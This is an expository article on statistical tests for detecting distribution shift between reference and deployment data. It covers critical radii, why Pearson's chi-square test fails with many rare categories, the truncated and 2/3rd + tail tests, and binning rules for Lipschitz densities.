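# Detecting distribution shift from a reference sample, and how rare inputs limit what a test can find

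## The comparison and what counts as detectable

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or check a system and the data it later receives in use. For example, a hospital might check a diagnostic model on scans from one make of scanner and then buy another. The model's accuracy on the old scans is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones, and its output may not reveal the problem. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes machine-learning systems as prone to such silent failures. It treats detecting shift as a statistical testing problem, in which a test compares the two sets of data and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

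Such tests are much older than machine learning. The survey *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023) starts the history with Karl Pearson's χ² test of 1900. Around 2000, computer scientists took up the same questions under the name "distribution testing", with more interest in how much data a test needs. Some differences are too small for any test to find with the data at hand, and the smallest detectable difference depends on both the reference distribution and the amount of data. Differences in rare inputs are the hardest to detect, because even a large sample contains few such inputs.

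### Samples, hypotheses and errors

The *reference sample* consists of m inputs that represent the distribution used to build or check the system. The *deployment sample* consists of n inputs the system receives in use. The basic theory treats the deployment inputs as independent draws from one distribution, P. The *null distribution*, P₀, is the distribution they follow if nothing has changed.

The null hypothesis is that P equals P₀. The alternative is that P lies at least some stated distance from P₀, and the usual distance is *total variation*: the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. For distributions with densities p and p₀ it equals half the area between the two curves,

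$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P_0)=\sup_A |P(A)-P_0(A)|=\tfrac12\int |p-p_0| = \tfrac12\,\|P-P_0\|_1 .$$

The *L1 separation*, written ε from here on, is the last quantity without the factor of one half. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap.

The total variation distance between reference and deployment limits how much the probability of any event can change. Suppose a classifier fails on 2% of reference inputs, and whether it fails depends only on the input. If the distance is 0.01, the failure rate in deployment is at most 3%. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, since a distance of 0.0001 can double the frequency of an event that occurs once in 10,000 reference inputs.

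A *test* is a rule that uses the deployment sample to decide whether to raise an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm when P equals P₀, and the *level* α is the highest false-alarm probability the user will accept. *Power* is the probability of an alarm for a given change in the distribution, and the probability of a miss, meaning no alarm despite that change, is one minus the power. Canonne shows that the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test on a single draw add up to at least 1 − TV(P, P₀). When TV(P, P₀) is 0.01, the best possible test of one input has error probabilities that sum to 0.99, compared with 1 for blind guessing, so a test needs many inputs to have useful power against a small change.

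The null hypothesis of exact equality is convenient but unrealistic. Rabanser and colleagues note that in practice distributions shift constantly, and often harmlessly. A more realistic null hypothesis is that P lies within some small distance of P₀. Computer scientists call testing this hypothesis *tolerant testing*, and according to Canonne it typically needs far more data than testing exact equality. Most of the known limits are for exact equality, so they tend to understate the data needed by a user who wants to ignore small changes.

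### Known null, sampled null, single input

People use "detecting shift" for at least three different tasks.

In a *goodness-of-fit test*, which computer scientists call "identity testing", the null distribution is fully known and the only data are the n deployment inputs. This test is appropriate when somebody designed the reference distribution, or when the reference sample is so large that its sampling error hardly matters.

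In a *two-sample test*, also called closeness testing, P₀ is unknown, and the tester has only m draws from it. Most real monitoring is of this kind. Two-sample testing can't be easier than goodness-of-fit testing because, as Canonne points out, anyone who knows P₀ can generate a reference sample from it and run a two-sample test. In general it is strictly harder, and how much harder depends on m.

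The remaining task is to judge whether one given input is unusual. Rabanser and colleagues class this as anomaly detection, and they say their shift detectors cannot decide whether a given input belongs to the reference distribution. An unusual input doesn't prove that a shift has occurred, because the reference distribution also produces unusual inputs at some rate. A shift can also consist entirely of ordinary inputs. In one experiment, they removed a fraction of the images of one class from the test data. This changed the class proportions, but every remaining image was a normal member of the original dataset.

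### The critical radius

Whether a change of size ε counts as detectable depends on the test, on the form of the change and on the error rates that one tolerates. Theorists settle the first two by assuming the best test and the worst change. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*, fix the level α and define the *critical radius* as the smallest separation at which some test misses no more than half the time, whatever form the change takes within a class C of permitted distributions:

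$$\epsilon_n(P_0)=\inf\Big\{\epsilon:\ \inf_{\phi}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal C,\ \|P-P_0\|_1\ge \epsilon} P(\phi=\text{no alarm})\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big\}.$$

The innermost supremum is the miss probability of a test φ for the change it is least likely to detect. The infimum over φ is the lowest value of this probability that tests of level α can achieve. The outer infimum is the smallest ε at which that lowest value is small enough.

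The way this radius shrinks as n grows, for one particular P₀, is the *local minimax rate*. The *global minimax rate* describes the same thing for the hardest null distribution in the class:

$$\epsilon_n(\mathcal C)=\sup_{P_0\in\mathcal C}\ \epsilon_n(P_0).$$

In many statistical problems the local and global rates agree up to a constant factor, so researchers long reported only the global rate. Balakrishnan and Wasserman show that the two can differ widely when testing for a changed distribution. The local rate applies to a user, who has one particular reference distribution rather than the worst in its class.

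The figure of one half is arbitrary. Chhor and Carpentier (2021), in *Local Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Hölder-Continuous Densities*, instead require the false-alarm probability and the worst-case miss probability to sum to less than a chosen constant. Such changes alter the radius by a constant factor, which the theory ignores but which matters when deciding how much data to collect. Canonne gives a general method for reducing a test's error probabilities from 1/3 to δ by splitting the data into 18 ln(1/δ) batches, running the test on each, and taking a majority vote. For δ = 1%, that means 83 batches, and therefore 83 times the data. Better methods need less data, but a minimax rate still gives only the scaling of the detectable difference with n, so the rate alone can't provide a guaranteed threshold.

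### Why no test works against every change

The class C is essential to these definitions. If inputs vary continuously and C contains every distribution, no test has useful power against all changes of a given size, however large n is. A standard construction shows why.

Suppose the null is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. We cut the interval into N equal cells, split each cell into two halves, and toss a coin for each cell to decide which half receives all of its probability. The new density is 2 on the chosen halves and 0 on the others, so its L1 separation from the null is 1 however the coins fall. This is a large change, since half of the input space now has probability zero.

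Suppose we draw n inputs. If no two land in the same cell, each lies in a half chosen by its own fair coin, and the inputs have exactly the joint distribution of n uniform draws. Only a *repeat*, two inputs in the same cell, carries any information about the coins, and the probability of a repeat is at most n²/(2N). With n = 100,000 and a trillion cells, this bound is 0.5%. Averaged over the coin tosses, the power of any test therefore exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most half a percentage point, and for at least one arrangement of halves the test's advantage is no larger than this average. On a continuous space N has no upper limit, so the advantage can be arbitrarily small.

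Each of these alternatives is easy to detect if we know which halves to check, but covering all of them with one test is hard. Lucien Le Cam found the general criterion, which Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026) restate and extend in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*. A test that works against every alternative must also work against one picked at random. Its worst-case power can therefore exceed its level by a given margin only if every mixture of null distributions differs from every mixture of alternatives by more than that margin in total variation, where the distributions are those of the whole sample. Le Cam showed that this condition is also sufficient when all the distributions have densities with respect to one common measure. Larsson and colleagues correct the condition for cases without a common measure. In one of their examples, no test of a single observation can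 separate the uniform distribution from a point mass at an unknown location, but two observations separate them perfectly because a point mass yields the same value twice.

Canonne calls the unrestricted continuous problem "trivially impossible" and cites LeCam (1973), *Convergence of Estimates Under Dimensionality Restrictions*; Balakrishnan and Wasserman credit the result to both Le Cam and Andrew Barron. In *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, Barron (1989) divided the input space into cells and asked when a test can detect any change of fixed size in the cell probabilities. Tests with exponentially small error probabilities exist if the number of cells that carry nearly all of the null probability is of the same order as n, but not if that number grows faster than n. A miss rate below one half is easier to achieve, and is possible with many more cells than inputs.

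The usual remedy for continuous data is to assume that the density is smooth. A density is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. Under this condition, the comb of halves can't have both narrow cells and large deviations from the uniform density. Within a cell of width h, a density that keeps the cell's total probability can differ from the uniform density by at most Lh, so a separation of ε requires h to be at least ε/L. There are then at most L/ε cells, so a large enough sample must have more than one point in some cell.

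Balakrishnan and Wasserman's guarantees depend on an assumption about deployment data that nobody has seen yet. The changed density, as well as the null, must satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so the guarantees do not cover an abrupt change on a very fine scale. Picking a test without thinking about assumptions still limits which changes can be detected. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that any nonparametric test has nearly flat power except against alternatives from a finite-dimensional set, and the choice of test fixes that set before any data arrive.

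### The floor at about 1/n

Smoothness does not help a test detect a change when the deployment sample contains no affected inputs. Suppose a fraction q of deployment inputs comes from a new source and the rest still follow P₀. The probability that n draws include no input from the new source is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nq), which is 37% for n = 100,000 and q = 1 in 100,000. When no such input is drawn, the sample is an ordinary sample from the null distribution, and any test raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate α. Power is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)ⁿ. At α = 1%, 50% power requires q to be at least 0.68/n, or about 7 inputs in a million for n = 100,000. A 95% chance of drawing at least one affected input requires n to be about 3/q.

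A similar limit holds for every other kind of change. The total variation distance between two samples of n independent draws is at most n times the distance for one draw, so power cannot exceed α + nε/2. At a level of 1%, every test has power below one half if the separation ε is less than 0.98/n. The same 1/n appears as a lower limit in Balakrishnan and Wasserman's formula for categorical data, but for most null distributions the critical radius is far larger.

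### A rare region with a known rate

Affected inputs in the deployment sample reveal a shift only if they stand out from what the reference distribution already produces. Suppose we choose a region of input space in advance, such as pedestrians on a motorway at night for a driving system, and know that its reference probability is exactly 1 in 10,000. If nothing has changed, a deployment sample of 100,000 inputs should contain 10 from this region on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2.

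The natural test counts the inputs in the region and raises an alarm if there are too many. An alarm at 18 or more would give false alarms 1.4% of the time, so a test at the 1% level has to wait for 19, where the false-alarm rate is 0.7%. The power then follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events:

| Deployment rate per 10,000 inputs | Expected count | Probability of an alarm |
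|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 10 | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 18% |
| 2 | 20 | 62% |
| 2.5 | 25 | 91% |
| 3 | 30 | 99% |

If the rate doubles, the test misses the change 38% of the time. If nothing else about the inputs has changed, the doubling is a change of 1 in 10,000 in total variation, which is ten times 1/n. The change is hard to detect because some inputs fall in the region even under the null distribution. If the region had been impossible under the null, a single input in it would have justified an alarm, and a new rate of only 0.3 per 10,000 would have triggered that alarm 95% of the time.

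More data helps. Canonne states that telling a probability of β from one of β(1 + η), with fixed error rates, takes a number of inputs proportional to 1/(βη²). With 200,000 inputs, the alarm threshold in the example moves to 32, and the test catches a doubling of the rate 91% of the time. Detecting a rise of one tenth takes about a hundred times as many inputs as detecting a doubling, which for this region means on the order of ten million. These results assume that the tester knows the reference rate exactly and chose the region before looking at the deployment data.

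## A known reference with many categories

A user who cannot name a risky region in advance has to watch the whole input distribution. Valiant and Valiant (2017), in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, give the example of a website owner who has a detailed record of visitors' IP addresses and wants to know whether the mix of visitors has changed. The reference is a list of K known probabilities, p₁ to p_K, sorted from the most common category to the rarest. The deployment sample gives a count Xᵢ for each category, and the expected count if nothing has changed is npᵢ, where n is the sample size. Statisticians call a test for any change in this list, with no region named in advance, an *omnibus test*.

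### Why Pearson's test fails

The classical omnibus test is Pearson's. It adds up the squared deviations from the expected counts, after dividing each by the expected count:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{(X_i-np_i)^2}{np_i}.$$

Dividing by the expected count puts common and rare categories on the same scale when every expected count is large. This fails when expected counts are far below 1. A category with an expected count of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the total if it does not appear and about 98 if it appears once. With many such categories, the total depends mostly on how many rare inputs happened to appear.

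Valiant and Valiant describe a case in which this hides a drastic change. Suppose two common categories have probability 1/4 each, and 500,000 rare categories share the remaining half. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, each common category should appear about 2,500 times. If their probabilities change to 1/8 and 3/8, the counts move to about 1,250 and 3,750. Either count alone would reveal the change, since each is almost 30 standard deviations from its expected value. Together, the two deviations add 1,250 to Pearson's statistic. But the number of rare inputs varies by about 50 from sample to sample, and each rare input adds about 98. The statistic therefore has a standard deviation of about 5,100 even when nothing has changed, and the shift moves it by only about a quarter of that.

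The exact variance of Pearson's statistic under the null distribution shows which references cause trouble:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\chi^2)=2(K-1)+\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^K\frac1{p_i}-K^2-2K+2\Big).$$

The variance of the textbook χ² distribution is only the first part, 2(K − 1). The second part can be very large when some pᵢ are tiny and others are not. If all categories are equally likely, the sum of 1/pᵢ is K², and the second part is slightly negative. Every input then adds the same amount to the statistic, and only repeats change the total. *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing and Learning*, a later chapter by Valiant and Valiant, gives the uniform reference as a case where Pearson's test needs about K inputs. The formula contradicts this for a fixed number of inputs, and so do the simulations below. Pearson's test fails because common and rare categories are mixed, and having many categories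 is not enough to make it fail.

### Testing when most categories never appear

For the hardest null distribution on K categories, the critical radius is

$$\epsilon_n\asymp\frac{K^{1/4}}{\sqrt n},$$

where ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor". Equivalently, the number of inputs has to be proportional to √K/ε². Estimating the whole distribution is much harder. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, a review of the subject, compare the testing rate with the best possible estimation error, which is of order √(K/n). An estimate with error ε therefore takes on the order of K/ε² inputs. With a million categories, the difference is a factor of a thousand.

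A test can work with far fewer inputs than categories because it can count repeats instead of estimating each category's probability. For example, if the reference is uniform over a million categories and deployment matches it, a sample of 10,000 deployment inputs should contain about 50 pairs in the same category, give or take 7, even though at least 990,000 categories don't appear. If half of the categories disappear and the rest double in probability, the expected number of pairs rises to 100, although no single category's count looks unusual.

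In general, a change of size ε multiplies the expected number of pairs by at least 1 + ε², and this increase exceeds the chance variation once nε² is well above √K. *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (Paninski, 2008) showed that this condition is sufficient and necessary for detecting the change. Since ε cannot exceed 2, a test needs n well above √K to find even the largest changes. With 1,000 inputs in the example, the expected number of pairs is one half, and most samples contain none.

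### The limit for one particular reference

The global rate is pessimistic for most references, because a long list of categories is much easier to check when a few of them hold most of the probability. Valiant and Valiant found the limit for each individual null distribution. In the notation of Balakrishnan and Wasserman, the calculation starts by setting categories aside from the rarest upwards, for as long as their total probability stays at or below a cut-off σ. These categories form the tail. The single most common category is set aside too. The categories that remain are the bulk, B_σ, and their probabilities give the quantity

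$$V_\sigma(P_0)=\Big(\sum_{i\in B_\sigma}p_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

which mathematicians call the 2/3-norm of the bulk. Up to a constant factor, no test can detect every change smaller than the solution of

$$\epsilon=\max\Big\{\frac1n,\ \sqrt{\frac{V_{\epsilon}(P_0)}{n}}\Big\}.$$

A matching test detects changes larger than a constant times the solution of the same equation with V_{ε/16} in place of V_ε. The two solutions have the same order of magnitude except for unusual distributions, in which most of V comes from categories that together have very little probability.

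For K equally likely categories, the 2/3-norm V equals √K, which recovers the global rate. This is the largest value V can take on K categories, so V² serves as an effective number of categories. If nearly all the probability is spread evenly over s categories, the critical radius is about s^(1/4)/√n, regardless of how many other categories there are.

Valiant and Valiant remark that the exponent 2/3 seems to have no simple intuition behind it. Reasoning about the test suggested 1/2 to them, and reasoning about the lower bound suggested 3/4. A rough calculation does produce it, though. Suppose a change moves each pᵢ up or down at random by δᵢ, with the δᵢ adding up to ε. The tester doesn't know the signs and has to rely on squared deviations. The quantity (Xᵢ − npᵢ)² − Xᵢ averages about 0 under the null and n²δᵢ² after the change, and its standard deviation is about √2·npᵢ. Each category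 therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio of nδᵢ²/(√2·pᵢ). If the test weights the categories in the best way, the squares of these ratios add up:

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^4}{p_i^2}.$$

The hardest change to detect makes this sum as small as possible for a given ε. Setting the derivative to zero makes δᵢ³ proportional to pᵢ², so δᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(2/3). The sum is then n²ε⁴/(2V²), which is large only if ε is well above √(V/n). The best weight for a category is its signal divided by its variance. This ratio is proportional to 1/pᵢ^(2/3), so the exponent 2/3 also appears in the test.

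This calculation breaks down for very rare categories (the tail) because it requires a δᵢ larger than pᵢ, and a probability cannot fall below zero. A large change in the tail must also increase the share of inputs that fall there. Valiant and Valiant give the example of a group of categories with total probability ε/3 and a change of size ε inside it. The group's new probability must be at least 2ε/3, twice the old one, and a number of inputs proportional to 1/ε is enough to detect the doubling. Rearranging probability within the tail can leave its total unchanged, but the size of such a change is at most twice that total.

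**The most common category.** Because probabilities add up to 1, a gain in one category means an equal loss across the others. At least half of the L1 separation must therefore come from outside the most common category, where it is easier to find if the remaining categories hold little probability. With two categories, of probability 1 − β and β, the bulk contains only the rare one and V equals β, so the formula gives a number of inputs proportional to β/ε². If the rare category's probability changes by a relative amount η, then ε is proportional to βη and the number of inputs is proportional to 1/(βη²), which matches Canonne's figure for a single region with a known rate.

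The critical radius ε appears on both sides of the equation because the size of the change determines which categories count as tail. A smaller ε leaves a smaller tail and a larger V. As ε rises from 0 to 1, the right-hand side never increases, so the equation has exactly one solution, which trial and error finds quickly.

Suppose the probabilities follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i over 10,000 categories, and n is 10,000. Ignoring the tail gives V ≈ 49 and a first guess of ε ≈ 0.07. At that ε the rarest half of the categories, which hold 7% of the probability, belong to the tail. Without them V drops to 34 and ε to 0.058. This slightly smaller ε moves some categories back into the bulk, and after a few rounds the answer settles at 0.06. For comparison, with constants omitted and the small effect of the tail ignored for equal categories:

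| Reference distribution | V | Critical radius ε for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equal categories | 100 | about 0.1 |
| 10,000 categories, pᵢ proportional to 1/i | 36 | about 0.06 |
| 100 equal categories | 10 | about 0.03 |

These figures give only the scaling, but the missing constant is easy to estimate when the categories are equally likely. Suppose every probability moves up or down by the same amount, and a test at the 5% level counts pairs of observations in the same category. A normal approximation gives the test 50% power when ε is about 0.15 for 10,000 categories and about 0.05 for 100, so the constant is roughly 1.5 in both cases. These separations are 0.075 and 0.025 in total variation.

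Valiant and Valiant also quantify how many more inputs tolerant testing requires. Their own test can be made to tolerate only very small differences, of order 1/n. With a uniform reference, distinguishing a fixed small difference from a fixed larger one requires on the order of K/log K inputs instead of √K. For 10,000 categories, that is about ten times as many, ignoring constants, and the ratio grows with K.

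### Three modified tests

The remedies for Pearson's test all begin by changing the numerator from (Xᵢ − npᵢ)² to (Xᵢ − npᵢ)² − Xᵢ. For a category with an expected count of 0.01, the new numerator is almost 0 if the category does not appear, about −0.02 if it appears once, and about 2 if it appears twice. A rare category therefore has a noticeable effect only if it appears more than once. The remedies differ in how they weight the categories and handle the tail.

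The *truncated χ² test*, which Balakrishnan and Wasserman proposed, also limits the divisor:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^K\frac{(X_i-np_i)^2-X_i}{\max\{1/K,\;p_i\}}.$$

Every divisor is at least 1/K, so the rarest categories no longer receive huge weights. In the example with 500,000 rare categories, the change moves the statistic by 2.5 null standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Pearson's. The user needs to know the reference probabilities and K, which must be finite, but not the size of the change. Balakrishnan and Wasserman prove that the test achieves the global rate K^(1/4)/√n. But it doesn't adapt to easier references, so it may need more data than necessary for them.

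Valiant and Valiant's own test achieves the local limit. Balakrishnan and Wasserman call it the *2/3rd + tail test*, and it works as follows:

1. Choose the size of change to look for, ε, and set the tail cut-off at σ = ε/8.
2. Set aside the tail and the most common category.
3. For the bulk, add up the modified squared deviations, dividing each by pᵢ^(2/3), and raise an alarm if the sum is too large.
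4. For the tail, count all inputs together and raise an alarm if there are too many.

The two alarms cover every change of size ε. At least ε/2 of the separation lies outside the most common category, so if less than ε/8 of it is in the bulk, at least 3ε/8 is in the tail. The tail had at most ε/8 of the probability before the change, so it must now have at least ε/4. Valiant and Valiant set the tail alarm halfway between these two levels, at a count of 3εn/16. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the tail should produce at most 125 inputs on average without a change, and the alarm threshold is 187.5. A change that the bulk statistic is likely to miss raises the average to at least 250.

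In the example with 500,000 rare categories, the bulk statistic moves by almost 40 standard deviations, even though it uses only one of the two common categories. Dividing by pᵢ^(2/3) still gives rare categories more weight than common ones, but the imbalance is much smaller than when dividing by pᵢ.

However, the user must specify ε before the test can separate bulk from tail. Nobody knows the size of a shift in advance, so in practice the user chooses ε by deciding which shifts matter. Balakrishnan and Wasserman show that one can instead solve the equation for the critical radius and set σ at a constant multiple of the solution, but the theory doesn't give the constant. More practically, they suggest running the test with several values of σ and dividing the allowed false-alarm probability among them, which is called a *Bonferroni correction*. With four values and an overall level of 4%,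 each test runs at 1%. In their review, they say this reduces power only a little if the user chooses the values carefully.

The *max test* avoids unequal weights. Balakrishnan and Wasserman based it on a method by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, which splits a distribution into parts that are nearly uniform. As before, the test sets aside the tail and the most common category. It then groups the remaining categories so that probabilities within a group differ by at most a factor of two. Within each group, it adds up (Xᵢ − npᵢ)² − Xᵢ without a divisor, and it raises an alarm if any group's sum is too large or the tail contains too many inputs. Common categories are never summed with very rare ones, so noise from the rare categories can't hide a change in a common one.

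The number of groups grows only with the logarithm of K/σ. For 10,000 categories and ε = 0.1, there are at most 20. The test divides its false-alarm probability among the groups. Its guaranteed critical radius is larger than the local limit by a factor that grows as a power of the number of groups. Like the 2/3rd + tail test, the test needs a value of ε. Its main advantage is a much simpler proof.

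Each of these tests has a formula for an alarm threshold that guarantees the false-alarm rate. These thresholds are very conservative, and at the 5% level the one for the truncated test is about 4.5 standard deviations above the null average. Balakrishnan and Wasserman recommend setting the threshold by simulation instead. Because the reference is known, a computer can draw many samples of n inputs from it, calculate the statistic for each, and set the threshold at the value that only a fraction α of the statistics exceed. Balakrishnan and Wasserman warn against normal or χ² approximations. When they simulated a power-law reference with 1,000 categories and 400 inputs, the distributions of both Pearson's statistic and the truncated statistic were far from normal.

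### How the tests compare in simulation

Balakrishnan and Wasserman compared the tests on 2,000 categories, with 200 inputs in their 2017 preprint and 300 in the 2019 published version. They used two references, a uniform distribution and a power law with pᵢ proportional to 1/i. For each, they tried a dense change, which moves every probability up or down at random, and a sparse change, which affects only two categories (the two most common, under the power law). They set every threshold from 1,000 simulated null samples and estimated power from 1,000 trials at each size of change.

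With the uniform reference, all the tests performed about equally well, including Pearson's test and another classical test, the likelihood ratio test, which compares observed and expected counts on a logarithmic scale. The 2/3rd + tail test was slightly weaker because it splits its false-alarm probability between two alarms.

The tests performed differently with the power-law reference. Pearson's test and the likelihood ratio test could "fail dramatically" against the sparse change, even when the change was large. This is the same failure as in the example with two common categories. With 300 inputs, the variance formula gives Pearson's statistic about 11 times the variance of the χ² distribution, and nearly all of the excess comes from categories that have not changed. The truncated test was weaker than the others against the dense change, despite being optimal in the global sense. The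 2/3rd + tail test performed well throughout, and Balakrishnan and Wasserman call it "remarkably robust". They did not include the max test in the comparison.

In additional simulations with the power law, they tried a test that adds up the squared deviations without a divisor. It had high power against the sparse change because large deviations in common categories dominate an unweighted sum. It performed poorly against the dense change, where much of the change is spread over rare categories.

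## A known reference density: how its spread and tails set the rate

Many inputs are measurements, such as a temperature or the size of a payment, and have no natural categories. The reference is then a density p₀. The tests for categories still apply if we cut the range of values into bins and count the inputs in each, but they can miss a change that only moves probability around inside a bin. Narrower bins reduce this problem but spread the data over more categories.

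### The uniform density

Around 1990, the statistician Yuri Ingster found the best compromise for a null distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the null and changed densities are both Lipschitz with constant L. A change of size ε can't hide inside bins narrower than about ε/L, so about L/ε equal bins are enough. Setting K = L/ε in the critical radius for K equal categories, K^(1/4)/√n, gives

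$$\epsilon\asymp\frac{(L/\epsilon)^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \epsilon_n\asymp L^{1/5}\,n^{-2/5}.$$

If L = 1 and there are a million inputs, the radius is about 0.004 and the test uses about 250 bins, ignoring constants. Estimating the density to the same accuracy would require on the order of 1/ε³ inputs, or 16 million.

The rate depends on how smooth the densities are. Chhor and Carpentier give the general form n^(−2s/(4s+D)), where D is the number of dimensions and s, the Hölder exponent, equals 1 for Lipschitz densities. If s is 1/2, two values of the density may differ by up to L times the square root of the distance between the points. The radius for a million inputs in one dimension is then about 0.01. If s is 2, the slope of the density must itself be Lipschitz, and the radius falls to about 0.002.

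These results require the null density to stay above some positive constant on a bounded region. Densities with tails, including the Gaussian, don't meet this condition.

### Why a transformation to uniform is not enough

Replacing each input x with F₀(x), the null probability of a value no larger than x, makes any continuous null distribution uniform between 0 and 1. It also preserves the total variation distance between the null and changed distributions, so it seems that Ingster's result should cover every case.

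However, the transformation alters which changes count as smooth. The density of the transformed deployment inputs is the ratio p(x)/p₀(x). A Lipschitz condition on this density limits how much the ratio can vary per unit of null probability rather than distance, so where inputs are rare, the ratio has to stay almost constant over long distances.

The Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, shows how restrictive this is. If its smallest value is 1, the probability of a value above x is x^(−β), where β is the tail index. A smaller β means a heavier tail. For β = 1/2, 2% of inputs exceed 2,500 and 1% exceed 10,000. If we divide the transformed data into 100 equal bins, all inputs between 2,500 and 10,000 fall into one bin. Suppose all the probability in this range moves to values between 6,000 and 10,000. The separation is then about 0.014, but the expected count in every bin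 stays the same. The change can be very smooth on the original scale, because so little probability is spread over thousands of units, but it is an abrupt jump on the transformed scale.

Balakrishnan and Wasserman call the transformed smoothness assumption "unnatural" and work on the original scale instead.

### The effective width of the reference

Their theorem covers any known Lipschitz density, including densities with unbounded tails. In one dimension, the quantity that matters is the *truncated T-functional*:

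$$T_\sigma(P_0)=\inf_{B:\;P_0(B)\ge 1-\sigma}\Big(\int_B\sqrt{p_0(x)}\,dx\Big)^2 .$$

Here B is any part of the input space that holds at least 1 − σ of the null probability. The infimum selects the part with the smallest integral, which means leaving out the regions where the density is lowest. Up to constants, the critical radius is the solution of

$$\epsilon=\Big(\frac{\sqrt L\;T_{\epsilon}(P_0)}{n}\Big)^{2/5}.$$

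As with categories, ε appears on both sides of the equation.

T measures the effective width of the null distribution. For a uniform density on an interval of width w, the square root of the density is 1/√w, which integrates to √w, and T without truncation is w. For a Gaussian with standard deviation ν, T is √(8π)·ν, or about 5ν, roughly the width of the interval that holds the middle 99% of the probability. The uniform has the largest T of all densities on a given bounded interval, so Ingster's case is the hardest for that interval.

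The factor √L makes the result independent of the units of measurement. A density with Lipschitz constant L can't be narrower than about 1/√L, because a tall, narrow peak needs steep sides. √L·T is therefore roughly the number of peaks of this minimum width that would fit side by side in the effective width. This number can't be much less than one, so no Lipschitz null distribution in one dimension has a critical radius that shrinks faster than n^(−2/5). In D dimensions, T becomes (∫p₀^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 2/(3 + D), and the radius becomes (L^(D/2)·T/n)^(2/(4+D)), which shrinks more slowly as n grows.

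Leaving out the tail keeps T finite. The square root of a density falls off much more slowly than the density itself, so for heavy-tailed distributions its integral over the whole range can be infinite. A count of the inputs in the tail covers the omitted part, as it does for categories.

Balakrishnan and Wasserman's lower and upper bounds again have the same form but different cut-offs, and the lower bound leaves out more of the tail. The difference can matter when the null distribution has a long, thin part with very little probability. Suppose 99% of the probability lies in an interval of width 1 and the other 1% is spread evenly over a width of a million. A cut-off of 1.5% removes all of the thin part, so T is about 1. A cut-off of 0.75% leaves a quarter of it, so T is almost 700. For a given ε, the number of inputs needed is proportional to T, so the two bounds can differ by the same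 factor. Chhor and Carpentier later found matching bounds by defining the tail differently and giving it an explicit term.

### Bins of varying width

The square root in T comes from choosing the bin widths optimally. Let h(x) be the width of the bin at x. A bin of width h can hide a change with an L1 separation of about Lh², since the Lipschitz condition limits the height of the hidden deviation to about Lh. Summing these separations over the bins gives about L∫h(x)dx, which must stay below some fraction of ε.

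Subject to that limit, the bins should be as easy to test as possible. For categories, the difficulty depends on the sum of the probabilities raised to the power 2/3. A bin has a probability of about p₀h, so this sum is approximately

$$\sum_i\big(p_0(x_i)\,h(x_i)\big)^{2/3}\approx\int p_0(x)^{2/3}\,h(x)^{-1/3}\,dx .$$

The integral is smallest when h is proportional to √p₀. The categorical quantity V then equals √(L/ε)·T, up to a constant. Setting ε equal to the categorical radius √(V/n) gives ε^(5/2) = √L·T/n, which is the formula in the theorem.

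Bins should therefore be wider where inputs are common and narrower where they are rare. Wide bins in the tail would leave too much room for hidden changes, while wide bins near the centre do little harm because the density there is high. For a Gaussian, a bin three standard deviations from the centre should be about a tenth as wide as a central one. Equal-probability bins, a common choice in practice, would be about 90 times as wide there as at the centre. Balakrishnan and Wasserman admit that their rule may seem counterintuitive, because it creates many bins that are likely to stay empty.

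The binning procedure starts with one interval that contains all but ε/1024 of the null probability. It repeatedly halves any bin that is too wide for the density at its centre. An additional limit on the width, p₀/(3L), ensures that the null density varies by at most a factor of two within a bin. Bins with extremely low density go into a single leftover bin instead of being halved forever. Finally, the procedure moves the least probable remaining bins into the leftover bin, as many as fit within a total probability of ε/512.

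Balakrishnan and Wasserman prove that two densities separated by ε still differ by at least ε/8 after this binning. They then apply the 2/3rd + tail test to the counts. As with categories, the user has to specify ε, and this version also requires L.

Balakrishnan and Wasserman suspected that, for densities smoother than Lipschitz, bins would be optimal only if the null distribution was uniform. Chhor and Carpentier replace the bins with kernel estimators, which are local weighted averages, and vary the width of the averaging window with the null density. They get matching bounds for these smoother densities too, under an extra technical condition.

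### Small bumps that look like noise

To prove that no other test can do better, Balakrishnan and Wasserman construct changes that are as hard as possible to detect. The construction resembles the comb of halves, but here the changes must be smooth. They divide the range into cells and toss a coin for each. On heads, the density rises slightly in one part of the cell and falls in another, and on tails, the rise and fall swap places. Either way, the cell's total probability stays the same.

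A cell of width h has room for a bump of height Lh at most, which contributes about Lh² to the separation. The noise in the cell depends on its null probability, p₀h. The calculation from the categorical case then gives a total squared signal-to-noise ratio of about

$$n^2\sum_i\frac{(Lh_i^2)^4}{(p_0(x_i)\,h_i)^2}=n^2L^4\sum_i\frac{h_i^6}{p_0(x_i)^2}.$$

For a fixed total separation ε, this sum is smallest when the cell width is again proportional to √p₀. The minimum is n²ε⁵/(L·T²), which is small when ε is well below (√L·T/n)^(2/5). The changes that are hardest to detect therefore have their largest bumps where the density is highest. A bump of a given size is harder to detect where there are many inputs than where there are few.

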